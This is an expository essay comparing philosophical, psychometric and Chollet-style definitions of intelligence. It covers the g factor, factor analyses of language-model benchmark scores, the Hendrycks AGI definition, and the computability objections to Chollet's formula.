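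The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, a book on the debate, finds McDowell's answer incomplete. Experts can usually give some reason afterwards, but it may be too banal to explain why they acted at that moment, and a more detailed account may be a reconstruction. Bird might have said that his teammate was open, but that was presumably also true at many moments when he didn't pass. This objection counts against any test that asks experts to explain themselves, including Aristotle's test of whether a person can teach, but not against McDowell's view that a reason can be specific to one situation. Neither McDowell nor Dreyfus doubted that the pass was intelligent. White writes in *Hubert Dreyfus* that Dreyfus took skilled coping as the model of human intelligence, and Dreyfus also concluded that a machine would need a body to be intelligent.

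### Having a skill and acquiring new ones

Ryle, Dreyfus, and Stanley and Williamson disagree about what goes on in a surgeon's mind during an operation, but all of them consider the operating itself intelligent. If they are right, the traditional distinction between intelligence and manual skill is misplaced. Having a skill may still differ from being able to acquire others. Ryle called this ability "the capacity to acquire capacities" and thought that puppies have some of it too.

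Suppose a surgeon with thirty years of experience adjusts calmly when bleeding starts in an unexpected place. When her hospital adopts a keyhole technique, she needs eighty operations to become competent at it, while a trainee who is still mediocre at everything needs twenty. Ryle would find plenty of intelligence in the surgeon's ordinary work, however slowly she learned the new technique. The trainee does better under Chollet's definition, as did the healer who needed only three patients, and the gap is wider because the surgeon began with more relevant knowledge.

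But the surgeon is learning too. Each time she deals with an unexpected bleed, she works out something she didn't know a minute before, and on Stanley and Williamson's account her skill is a readiness to do this. Ryle's trained recruit also had to be able to teach himself. So a skill of the intelligent kind already includes some ability to learn within its own field. The surgeon lacks the ability to learn quickly further away from what she has practised, but that is a matter of degree.

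It also matters why she is slow. Her fingers may be stiffer than the trainee's, or thirty years of habit may lead her to make the wrong movements. Stiff fingers would be like the difference between the two weightlifters, and would not be evidence about her intelligence. The habits are harder to classify, since they are part of what makes her good at the old operations. Learning one technique quickly also wouldn't establish that the trainee learns quickly in general, since he might learn keyhole surgery in a month but never manage to learn Portuguese.

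Ryle might reply that learning is another thing people know how to do, so the trainee only has a different skill from the surgeon. This must be partly true, because people can get better at learning. But it can't be entirely true, for a reason much like Ryle's own regress. If people had to learn every skill by using a learning skill they had already learned, nobody could ever have learned anything. Some ability to learn must exist before any training, though training will have altered it by the time an adult is tested.

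## General ability inferred from correlated test scores, in people and in machines

People who know a lot of words tend to be better than average at arithmetic, and also at puzzles that contain no words. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found this pattern among schoolchildren. Their marks in classics correlated with their marks in mathematics and, to some extent, with how well they could tell musical notes apart. He proposed that one general ability underlies all of these.

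Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities, still separates ability from skill in roughly Spearman's way. Psychometricians give many tests to many people, whereas Ryle would have watched one clown several times. Psychometricians attribute whatever the scores have in common to ability, and the rest to skill at a particular test or to luck.

### How g comes out of a table of correlations

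A correlation of 0 between two tests means that a good score on one is no guide to the other, and a correlation of 1 means that the scores rise and fall exactly together. Suppose a psychologist gives four tests to a large group of people and gets these (invented) correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Mental rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Vocabulary | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
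| Arithmetic | | | 0.30 |

All six are positive, a pattern that psychologists call the positive manifold. Now assume that each score mixes one general factor, *g*, with something that matters only for that test. The weight of *g* in a test is the test's loading. If the assumption holds, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so the psychologist can work backwards:

1. Multiply the correlation of matrices with vocabulary by that of matrices with arithmetic, and divide by that of vocabulary with arithmetic. The loadings of vocabulary and arithmetic cancel, leaving the square of the loading of matrices: 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. The loading is therefore 0.8.
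2. Divide each correlation in the top row by 0.8. This gives loadings of 0.7 for vocabulary, 0.6 for arithmetic and 0.5 for mental rotation.
3. Check the two correlations not used so far. Vocabulary and rotation should correlate at 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and arithmetic and rotation at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, as they do.

The squared loadings average 0.435, so *g* accounts for about 44% of the variation in scores. This is realistic, since *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% in human samples.

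Real tables never fit this neatly. If vocabulary and arithmetic correlated at 0.60 instead of 0.42, perhaps because schools teach both, one factor could not explain the table, and the psychologist would add a smaller factor for those two tests. In 1993, the psychologist John Carroll surveyed many such analyses and arranged the factors in three layers, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and narrow abilities such as mental rotation at the bottom. The current version, Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, has about 16 broad abilities. Skill at one particular rotation test lies below all three layers.

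*g* describes differences between test-takers. If everyone scored the same, there would be no correlations and no *g*, even if they were all highly intelligent. Ilić and Gignac point out that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually refers to a level of ability, often the human level, whereas *g* appears among people at every level. A group of machines could all perform poorly and still have a very strong general factor, provided that the slightly better ones were better at everything.

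### Fluid ability and the unpractised test-taker

In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided general ability in two. People use fluid ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallized ability to apply knowledge and procedures they have already learned. The standard tests are matrix puzzles for fluid ability and vocabulary for crystallized ability. Crystallized ability is more than skill, since it shows in many tasks and people presumably needed some fluid ability to acquire it. But fluid ability is much closer to what people mean by intelligence when they contrast it with skill.

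Whether a test measures fluid ability depends on who takes it. A matrices item is an unfamiliar problem for someone who has never seen one, but it is more like a vocabulary item for someone who has learned the dozen rules that designers tend to use. Testers therefore have to assume that people have not practised, because practice raises scores. John Hausknecht and colleagues combined 50 studies in 2007 and found that people taking an ability test for the second time gained about a quarter of a standard deviation, or roughly 4 IQ points. Few people would say that the test-takers had become more intelligent. Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues found in the same year that such gains are smallest on the tests with the highest *g* loadings, as expected if practice mainly improves the part of a score specific to each test.

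A whole population can get practice without meaning to. James Flynn, a political scientist, reported in 1987 that IQ scores had risen in 14 countries, and the typical rate was about 3 points per decade. Dutch conscripts gained around 20 points on a matrices test between 1952 and 1982. By the standards of 1982, then, the average conscript of 1952 had an IQ of about 80, which is hard to believe of men who had been running the country perfectly well. (The rise is easy to overlook, because publishers periodically reset the average to 100.)

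The gains were larger on matrices than on vocabulary, which counted against the hope that wordless tests would be independent of upbringing. Flynn attributed the gains to modern life, which he said trains people to classify things and to reason about hypothetical cases. Someone in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, an answer that earns less credit than saying both are mammals. Other researchers give more weight to nutrition or to smaller families. If Flynn is even partly right, everyday life can prepare people for a test they have never seen.

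### Whether g causes anything

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that produces the pattern. Few researchers deny that the pattern exists, but they have long disputed whether a single capacity produces it. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern can arise without any general ability. If the mind contains many small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random half of them, then any two tests will share about half of the elements each one uses, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5.

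Han van der Maas and colleagues gave a different explanation in 2006, which they called mutualism. Abilities start out independent but help one another to grow, as when a child with a large vocabulary gets more out of an arithmetic book. Each ability *x* grows until it reaches a limit, set by the child's own resources *K* for that ability plus a boost from the other abilities. With two abilities and a boost of strength *m*, growth stops when

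- *x*₁ = *K*₁ + *m x*₂
- *x*₂ = *K*₂ + *m x*₁

Solving these gives *x*₁ = (*K*₁ + *m K*₂)/(1 − *m*²), and the same for *x*₂ with *K*₁ and *K*₂ swapped. Each adult ability depends on both resources, so the two abilities correlate across people even if the resources don't. In that case, if the resources vary equally, the correlation is 2*m*/(1 + *m*²). A modest boost of *m* = 0.3 produces a correlation of 0.55, slightly more than is typical of real tests.

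Process overlap theory, which Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is about what happens during a test. Every item needs some specialized processes, such as picturing an object from another side, and some executive ones, such as keeping the goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Executive processes are needed almost everywhere, especially in fluid tests, and they act as a bottleneck. Someone who is brilliant at rotating shapes but forgets the question halfway through still gets the item wrong. Scores therefore correlate, and Kovacs and Conway regard *g* as a summary of many processes, much as a price index summarizes many prices. (One could object that a small set of processes needed for nearly everything is not so different from a general ability.)

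Defenders of *g* reply that it is too stable to be an accident of test design. Krakauer, who doesn't think *g* should be the standard for AI, sets out their case fairly. General factors from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95. *g* predicts job performance, education and health. Researchers have also found a general factor in mice. Gignac reported in 2014 that the general factor is about as strong in small children as in adults. This challenges mutualism in particular, because the model seems to imply that the factor should strengthen as abilities grow together.

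Most of this evidence fits more than one explanation. Two large samples of Thomson's elements would also agree closely, and an index can predict things without causing them, as a price index predicts strikes. Evidence about development is more useful but mixed. Rogier Kievit and colleagues found in 2017 that teenagers and young adults with better reasoning went on to gain more vocabulary, and that those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, as mutualism predicts.

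Why people's test scores correlate hardly matters for predicting how someone will do at college, but it matters more when the test-taker isn't human. If a single capacity produces the correlations, one might hope to find the same capacity in other kinds of test-taker. If they arise because human abilities strengthen one another during childhood, or because different tasks draw on the same limited human attention, there is no particular reason to expect them in a test-taker that developed differently and has different limits on its attention.

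### When the same score means something else

Psychometricians have a precise condition for comparing groups, called measurement invariance. In the simplest version, a person's expected score on an item is *a* + *b* × ability, where *a* reflects how easy the item is and *b* how strongly it depends on the ability. The item is invariant if *a* and *b* are the same in both groups, so that people of equal ability can expect equal scores whichever group they belong to. The groups may still differ in average ability. (The full definition requires the same whole distribution of scores at each level of ability.)

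Repeating a list of digits backwards is a reasonable test of working memory in people, who have to hold the digits in mind while they reverse them. But a program that keeps the whole question in a file can reverse the list with one instruction. For such programs, *a* is very high and *b* is close to zero, and a perfect score is not evidence of anything a psychologist would call memory.

Invariance can fail even between generations. In 2004, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues tested it on several sets of scores showing the Flynn effect, and found that gains in the abilities that explained differences within each group did not fully account for the later group's higher scores. If a test doesn't measure quite the same thing in Dutch people born thirty years apart, we can't assume that it does in a person and a language model. To check, researchers would have to give people and models the same items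 and compare the two sets of *a*s and *b*s. The factor analyses of AI scores described below used only models, so they can't settle this.

### General factors in the scores of AI models

AI models have a stronger positive manifold than people do. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 language models from a public repository, removed near-duplicates, and compared the scores of the remaining 591 on 12 tests. The correlations averaged 0.73, against 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. Part of the difference comes from the length of the tests. Some had thousands of items, far more than a person could sit through, and longer tests give more reliable scores and therefore higher correlations. On the six shortest tests, the correlations still averaged 0.63. The tests were also all verbal or mathematical, and none covered spatial skills such as mental rotation.

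Ilić and Gignac did not find the hierarchy of abilities seen in people. They had expected four broad abilities but found one, which combined reading with specialized knowledge. They found no separate fluid ability, though they admit their tests of it were poor. One was a sentence-completion test, with items such as what a woman does next with a bucket and a dog that is avoiding its bath. They leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or just achievement.

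Other analyses have found an even more dominant factor:

- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and 10 tests, and one factor accounts for 75% of the variation.
- *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers 83 models and creative tasks in six domains, and one factor accounts for 81.5%. It survives when the analysis controls for fluid reasoning.
- Krakauer used 19 models and 5 tests (general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and hard science questions), and one factor accounts for 90%.

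Krakauer's figure is for a principal component, which counts some of each test's own variation as shared. In the invented table above, the same method would put the general factor's share at 57% instead of 44%.

A more serious difficulty is that such a sample mixes older and newer models, unlike a sample of adults from the same generation. If a psychologist tested children aged 5 to 15 together, vocabulary, arithmetic and shoe size would correlate strongly because all three increase with age. Something similar happens with models because newer ones are usually better at everything. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the general factor fell from 90% to 77%.

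Size may have a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 19 reasoning tasks and found an average correlation of 0.64, which dropped to 0.48 after controlling for the number of adjustable values in each model. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in such studies largely reflects size. The evidence for this is not entirely clear, because size explained only about 47% of the variation in that factor. The factor also split into two of roughly equal weight when Kearns corrected for the way scores bunch up near chance and near 100%, before including size in the analysis. The positive manifold is still fairly strong after controlling for size.

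Krakauer also claims that the general factor is now declining. It accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among models from the following six months. Krakauer takes this as a sign that developers had begun to specialize, but each period included only seven models. A further fall to 64% is based on four models and a smaller set of tests, which is too little data for a significance test.

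Krakauer also finds that most of the correlations left after removing the general factor are negative, and infers that models gain in one ability at the expense of another. This inference is weak because, once a model's overall level is removed, scores above that level on one test must be balanced by scores below it on others. With five tests of about equal weight, the remaining correlations must average near −0.25 almost regardless of what the models are like, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The individual pairings are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates positively with hard science, and school arithmetic with programming.

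These models have also had practice. Their training text covers much of the internet and includes some test items, and developers know the popular tests and try to do well on them. A general factor in the scores could therefore partly reflect how much effort each company puts into tests overall. This resembles the Flynn effect, except that some of the preparation is deliberate.

### Borrowing the human map of abilities

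*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy as given rather than looking for factors in AI scores. It divides the total score equally among ten abilities, worth 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning (close to fluid ability), working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

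The scores for separate abilities are more interesting than the total. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and 7 out of 10 for reasoning, where GPT-4 had none. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories, such as the plot of a film that the user had shown them the previous weekend. An adult with GPT-5's profile would be a neurological patient, rather like H.M. The total hides this because points for mathematics can make up for missing memory, although only 100% counts as AGI.

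Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and movement because they want to measure what a mind can do, not how good its sense organs or moving parts are. But a fifth of the marks are for seeing and hearing, and some of the marks for speed depend on reaction time and moving a pointer. Helen Keller, whom Binet cited as proof that intelligence doesn't need good senses, would have lost most of the 20 points for vision and hearing and some of those for working memory. The definition is openly human-centred, which is reasonable for judging how closely a machine resembles an educated adult with ordinary senses, but less suitable for measuring general intelligence. It also assumes that the ten abilities are separate in a machine because they are separate in people, but Ilić and Gignac's attempt to find just four of them failed.

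Whether an AI system has general intelligence depends partly on the definition used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that AI already counts as AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks. The evidence from 2024 and 2025 could support this claim under a definition based on performance, but not under Hendrycks and colleagues' profile-based definition or Chollet's, which is based on efficiency in learning skills.

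The unevenness became very visible in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for decades. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games that come without instructions. Such a gap would be astonishing in a person, because human abilities correlate. It could mean that the model's abilities were far more uneven than a human's, or that the puzzles didn't measure the same thing in the model as in people, which would be a failure of invariance. The puzzle score later changed with the interface, which shows that at least some of the gap came from such a failure.

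### Breadth without a hidden trait, and scales of demand

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators need only measure how broadly a system performs, without inferring an ability behind its scores. They sort tasks by difficulty and plot the success rate at each level. They define a system as general if it succeeds consistently on easier tasks and fails sharply above some level of difficulty, rather than having its successes scattered across easy and hard tasks. A program that can do only trivial tasks would count as very general, so a second measure is needed for how difficult a task the system can do. Someone also has to decide which tasks are difficult, and the answer can depend on the test-taker, since a calculator can easily multiply ten-digit numbers that people would struggle with.

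Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to set the difficulty of test items in advance. Their team included Hernández-Orallo, who had long argued that general systems need tests of ability as well as tests of particular tasks. They wrote 18 scales to rate what an item demands of whoever attempts it, each running from 0 to 5 and above. The scales include logical reasoning, understanding other minds, and knowledge of natural science. GPT-4o, a language model, rated 16,108 test items on every scale. On a sample of items, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings that five people had agreed on.

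The method gives each model an ability on each scale, defined as the level of demand at which it has an even chance of success, ignoring items that demand more of something else. Unlike a percentage score, this ability estimates something about the model that doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard items in the test. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the relevant items on knowledge of natural science correctly and has an ability of 4.3. If a tester added 500 copies of the hardest ones, its score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same.

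Zhou and colleagues worked out each of their 15 models' abilities from that model's answers alone. This avoids a weakness of factor analysis, whose results depend on which models are in the sample and can change when new ones are added. One of their 18 scales addresses the practice problem by rating how unusual an item is, and so how unlikely a model is to have met something similar in training. With their item ratings, they predicted success on unfamiliar tests better than with the rival methods they tried.

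The scales no longer depend on a population of test-takers, but they depend on people in other ways. Zhou and colleagues wanted scales that humans could understand, and took most of the abilities from research on humans and other animals. One scale rises with the time a fully competent human would need for the item. A system built very differently from a human might solve a level 5 item easily but be unable to solve a level 2 item. A tester could at least notice this, because the system's success rate would not fall as the demands rose. The tester would then be unable to assign a level to its ability.

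## Intelligence as efficiency in learning skills

Two systems can score the same on every scale of ability even if one needed ten examples of each kind of problem and the other needed ten million. Chollet would call the first more intelligent, provided that it didn't start out knowing more. The idea is older than AI. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, quotes the psychologist H. Woodrow, who defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity" (nearly Ryle's phrase). Chen also observes that people are readier to call someone gifted for learning fast than for knowing a lot. Chollet added an argument that skill can't stand in for intelligence, and a formula for what to measure instead.

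### Two ways to buy a skill

Developers can achieve almost any level of skill at a fixed task by giving a program knowledge or data. They can supply knowledge by working out how to do the task and writing that method into the program, as Sanghi and Dowe's student did with the IQ questions. Chollet illustrates the use of data with a hashtable, a simple kind of lookup table.

A program could play a video game using a table of situations, each stored with a good response. In each new situation, it would find the most similar one in the table and copy the response. It would play badly with only a hundred games on file, but with enough games, almost every new situation would closely resemble a stored one. The program could then play as well as its makers were willing to pay for, using the same crude method. Shannon's imaginary dictionary of chess positions works in much the same way, except that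 someone would have had to work out the correct moves.

Real systems are more sophisticated than a lookup table, but some have also needed a huge amount of practice. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had practised for the equivalent of about 45,000 years. When OpenAI let the public play against it, a few players found ways within days to beat it repeatedly.

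In a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin says nobody would call a lookup table intelligent, even one large enough to handle any task that someone can do through a keyboard. People used to reply that such a table would be bigger than the visible universe. Maudlin considers this beside the point, because the example only has to show that a system can produce good output without being intelligent. That seems right, but the size still matters for judging real systems. Since nobody could build the table, a machine of ordinary size that did equally well would have to be doing something other than looking up answers.

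Chollet concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is itself to learn many different new tasks.

### New to the system, or new to its developer

A program "generalizes" when it handles situations it hasn't met before. Chollet points out that this standard is too easy to meet if the programmer has already met them. Suppose an engineer studies a thousand photographs of cats and dogs and then writes rules for telling them apart. The finished program has never processed a photograph, so even those thousand are new to it. What Chollet calls system-centric generalization considers only the program's own history. Developer-aware generalization treats the engineer as part of the system, so the program gets credit only for photographs that are new to both.

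Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalization, according to how far the new situations are from the old:

- A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible game doesn't generalize at all, because it faces no uncertainty.
- Local generalization means handling new examples of a familiar kind, such as unseen photographs of cats after training on many others.
- Broad generalization means coping with a whole field of activity, including situations that the developers could not have foreseen. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would have it.
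- Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met. In 2019 Chollet credited only humans, and possibly some other animals, with this.

He also doubted in 2019 that any AI system had gone beyond local generalization. That would be hard to maintain now that GPT-5.6 Sol has settled the cycle double cover conjecture, in 2026. The conjecture was not one more example of a familiar kind, and no developer could have written in the answer. This result does not show how broadly the model generalizes outside mathematics.

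### Task, system and skill program

To turn this into a measurement, Chollet separates the thing that learns from the thing that performs. The intelligent system learns, and what it produces is a skill program, which does the task. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The task produces a situation, such as a position on a chessboard.
2. The intelligent system writes a skill program, and the program gives a response.
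3. The task assigns the response a score and sends feedback to the system.
4. The system updates itself in the light of the feedback, the task moves on, and the next round begins.

A curriculum is the whole record of situations, responses and feedback in one course of training. The evaluation follows training and uses the last skill program, which the intelligent system can no longer rewrite. The program may still keep track of what is happening in the task.

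Skill is therefore a property of the program, and intelligence is a property of whatever produced it. For Deep Blue, the chess software is the skill program and the team at IBM is the intelligent system. The separation is harder to picture in a person, because nobody can test a chess player's skill apart from the player.

The formalism also fixes in advance which situations can occur and which responses are possible. Chollet likens this to an animal's sensors and motors, which set limits on what it can perceive and do. The simplification is sensible, but anyone who applies the definition must first choose an interface. Two learners with different bodies can attempt the same task only if both can receive its situations and produce its responses.

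In *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) adopt Chollet's definition because it doesn't depend on particular human accomplishments such as speech, which requires a human vocal tract. They note that chimpanzees can learn sign language, though much more slowly than people, and suggest that chimpanzees are less intelligent "in this domain at least". Signing removes the unfair demand on the voice, but Juliani and colleagues also say that the comparison must allow for built-in advantages. Human children may well be born with a special readiness for language. If so, part of the difference in speed is due to what the child started with, and the number of lessons alone can't show how much.

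### Measuring what a learner knows and what it still needs

Chollet measures knowledge with algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a piece of information. A million zeros have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

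Complexity can also be measured relative to something one already has. Given a copy of the coin-flip record with heads and tails swapped, a program only has to swap them back, so the record's complexity relative to the copy is tiny.

For a given task and a required level of skill, θ, *Sol* is the shortest skill program that reaches θ. *H*(*Sol*) is its complexity, and *H*(*Sol* | *x*) is its complexity relative to *x*. The definition uses three quantities, each a fraction of *H*(*Sol*).

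**Priors, *P*.** These are the part of the solution that the system contains before training:

*P* = [*H*(*Sol*) − *H*(*Sol* | system at the start)] / *H*(*Sol*)

If the system already contains the whole solution, *P* is 1. Knowledge that is irrelevant to the task doesn't raise *P*, so storing the plays of Shakespeare in a chess program doesn't change its *P* for chess.

**Experience, *E*,** measures how much the new data in each round of training could reduce the information the system still needs to reach the solution. These reductions are added up and divided by *H*(*Sol*). Data that repeats what the system already knows adds nothing to *E*, but information it could have used counts even if it failed to absorb it.

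**Generalization difficulty, *GD*.** This expresses how different the evaluation is from the training. A learner driver who has practised only on dry roads can do perfectly well by braking late. If the test takes place on ice, the simplest behaviour that worked in practice is far from what the driver now needs. Formally, take the shortest program that performs as well as possible in training, and ask how much of *Sol* is still missing. In the developer-aware version, one also has the system's starting knowledge to draw on:

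*GD* = *H*(*Sol* | best training program, system at the start) / *H*(*Sol*)

A value near 0 means that training and priors together provide almost all of the solution, and a value near 1 means that they hardly help.

### The formula and an example

Chollet's measure of intelligence is then

*I* = average over tasks of [ω × θ × expected value of *GD* / (*P* + *E*)]

Here ω is the value that the evaluator places on the task. To allow for luck in training, the expected value averages *GD* / (*P* + *E*) over every curriculum the system might get, weighted by how likely each curriculum is. A curriculum that leaves the system short of the required skill contributes zero.

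A system's intelligence score is an average over a scope, the set of tasks that the evaluator has chosen, so the score is always relative to that scope. Chollet chooses tasks within human experience.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill level on a single task with one possible curriculum. Value, skill and probability are all set to 1, and *Sol* is 100 bits long. System A starts with 20 of those bits and receives another 30 from its training. The best training program and A's priors together lack 60 of the 100 bits. System B starts with 70 bits and receives 20 from its training, and the best training program and B's priors together lack 20.

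| | *P* | *E* | *GD* | *GD* / (*P* + *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 |
| System B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.22 |

A test of skill would end in a tie. Someone who only counted practice would prefer B, which needed less. By Chollet's measure, A is more than five times as intelligent. (The numbers are there to show the arithmetic. A learner that makes no random guesses and ends up with exactly the shortest solution must have got all of it from its starting state or its data, so *P* and *E* would add up to at least 1. To manage with 0.5, A must have been lucky or found a different program that was also good enough.)

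B's priors lower its score in two ways. They increase the denominator, and they reduce *GD*, because a system that starts with most of the solution has little left to work out. Whatever the training, the missing part of the solution is at most the part that was missing at the start, so *GD* can't exceed 1 − *P*, apart from small constants. For B the limit is 0.3. If priors affected only the denominator and *GD* stayed at 0.6, B would score 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67.

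For this reason, the definition gives almost no credit for skill that comes from a prewritten solution or unlimited data. If a program's author has written in the entire solution, *P* = 1 and therefore *GD* = 0. If unlimited data lets the training cover every situation in the evaluation, the best training program is already a solution, and *GD* again falls to about zero. The hashtable therefore scores close to zero even if it plays superbly.

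It is less obvious whether priors should count twice. One could argue that *GD* describes the size of the achievement and *P* + *E* what was needed to reach it, and that priors affect both. But useful knowledge can also come from earlier intelligent learning, and a well-informed adult loses credit for that knowledge on every related task. Chollet accepts this because he wants to measure future learning.

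Chollet's formula measures how efficiently a system uses information. He mentions that one might also want a system to save time, energy and computing power, but leaves these out. Later writers tend to conflate these kinds of efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of attempts at his puzzles, reports that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, and presents this as support for his view. But that figure comes from an analysis of cost against performance. A system that spends a very long time on three examples may be expensive to run and still use its information very efficiently.

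### Quantities that nobody can calculate

In *On a measure of intelligence*, the computer scientist Gurevich (2024) finds the formal part of the definition unconvincing because complexity depends on the programming language in which one writes the shortest program. The usual defence is that changing the language shifts every complexity by at most a fixed amount, which can be neglected. But *GD* is a ratio, and Gurevich shows that adding a fixed amount to its numerator and denominator can change it greatly. Suppose the numerator is 1 and the denominator 100, so that *GD* is 0.01. In a language where every complexity is a million higher, *GD* for the same task is 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, which is almost 1.

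A language that required every program to start with the same million meaningless bits would have this effect, but nobody would choose it. Gurevich agrees that one could in principle settle on a single language with as little as possible built into it. He also objects that no procedure can compute algorithmic complexity in general, or even approximate it to within a fixed margin, and this objection is harder to answer.

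A working program sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest one, but it can be impossible to prove that no shorter program exists. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) explains that, by a theorem of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, no formal system can prove that a string's complexity exceeds a certain size. This is a particular problem for *P*, which depends on the difference between two complexities. Suppose the shortest known solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, or 400 with the help of what the system being tested already contains. *P* then appears to be 0.6. If somebody later discovers a 400-bit solution that needs no help, *P* may turn out to be zero.

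Researchers have sometimes got round such problems by using a computable substitute. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes the C-Test, in which Hernández-Orallo ranked sequence puzzles by a kind of complexity that is computable because it also takes account of a program's running time. The test produced sensible results when people took it. But it measures only the complexity of its items and has no measure of the test-taker's priors, which are the hardest part to estimate.

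Another approach is to build the tasks so that the experimenter knows what is new. In *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026), each task combines several rules, and the experimenters hold some of them back. The number and choice of missing rules determine the difficulty, so they can measure generalization without calculating complexity. However, the worlds are very simple. According to the paper, the first three levels involve only local generalization, and the next is a small step towards broad generalization.

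Gurevich thinks that the mathematics isn't important to Chollet's approach and can serve as inspiration. I agree. The formula is useless for calculation but rather good as a checklist. A tester who follows it will say which tasks are in scope, use tasks that nobody prepared for, and limit both practice and built-in knowledge. Chollet's own grid puzzles follow the checklist, and scoring them doesn't involve calculating *P*, *E* or *GD*.

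A drawback of this approach is that it has to use puzzles as a proxy for efficiency in learning skills. Aguilera Briones considers this the strongest criticism of the approach, since a test built from one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles. The usual reply is that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so failing them indicates a real gap in ability. That is a fair reason to treat failure as evidence of a gap, but a weaker reason to treat success as evidence of general intelligence.

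### Where to start counting

A newborn baby has had almost no experience, but Pothos and Widdows point out that evolution has been improving visual perception for hundreds of millions of years, and specifically human abilities for hundreds of thousands. If a child's experience included that of its ancestors, no human would be an efficient learner. Pothos and Widdows also consider the brain an example of a brute-force approach. It has more than 80 billion neurons and about 100 trillion connections, while GPT-4, which people criticize for its size and training cost, needed about a trillion adjustable numbers and around $100 million to train.

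Chollet treats what people inherit from evolution as priors. A person's experience is counted from birth, and *P* depends on what the newborn already has, regardless of how many generations it took to evolve. *P* is modest for most of the tasks people care about, because natural selection can pass on only what fits into the genes and stays useful for a long time. A baby may be born prepared to recognize faces, but not to play chess.

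The choice of starting point determines whether *P* or *E* covers evolution, and this changes the total even though the two are added together in the denominator. *E* includes all the useful information that was available, and the ancestors must have missed or lost most of theirs, so counting from the first living cell would make the total enormous. The best reply is that the measure applies to a particular system, and a lineage of animals is a different system from a child. The child may be an excellent learner even if the lineage is a terrible one.

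Language models make the same question harder to answer. After training, a model can often learn a new task from an explanation and a few examples given in conversation, without any change to its adjustable numbers. In Chollet's scheme, the training procedure looks like the intelligent system, and the model looks like the skill program it produced. But during the conversation the model is acquiring a skill, which is what an intelligent system does in that scheme.

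A tester can apply the scheme to either the training procedure or the finished model, as long as they say which. To judge the training procedure, they would count the training text as experience, and the procedure would rate as very inefficient compared with a child learning to talk. To judge the finished model, they would treat the training text as a source of priors and count only the examples in the conversation as experience.

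Suppose a user invents a card game and explains it to a model with three sample hands. The model's training text will have included a lot about cards but nothing about this game, so playing it well counts substantially toward the model's intelligence. If the game is just whist with the suits renamed, *P* is close to 1 and playing it well counts for very little.

The scheme is still valid, but applying it requires knowing how much of the solution was already in the training text, which is difficult when that text runs to trillions of words. It is also difficult to know how much a human adult has learned from forty years of playing cards, but testers can ask about that experience.

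### Learners who speed up or slow down

Chen objects that measuring learning efficiency assumes a constant rate of learning. In his example, student A learns quickly at first but slows down after mastering 90% of the material. Student B starts more slowly but learns faster than A at the 90% mark. Most subjects have no definite end, so it is unclear which student is more intelligent.

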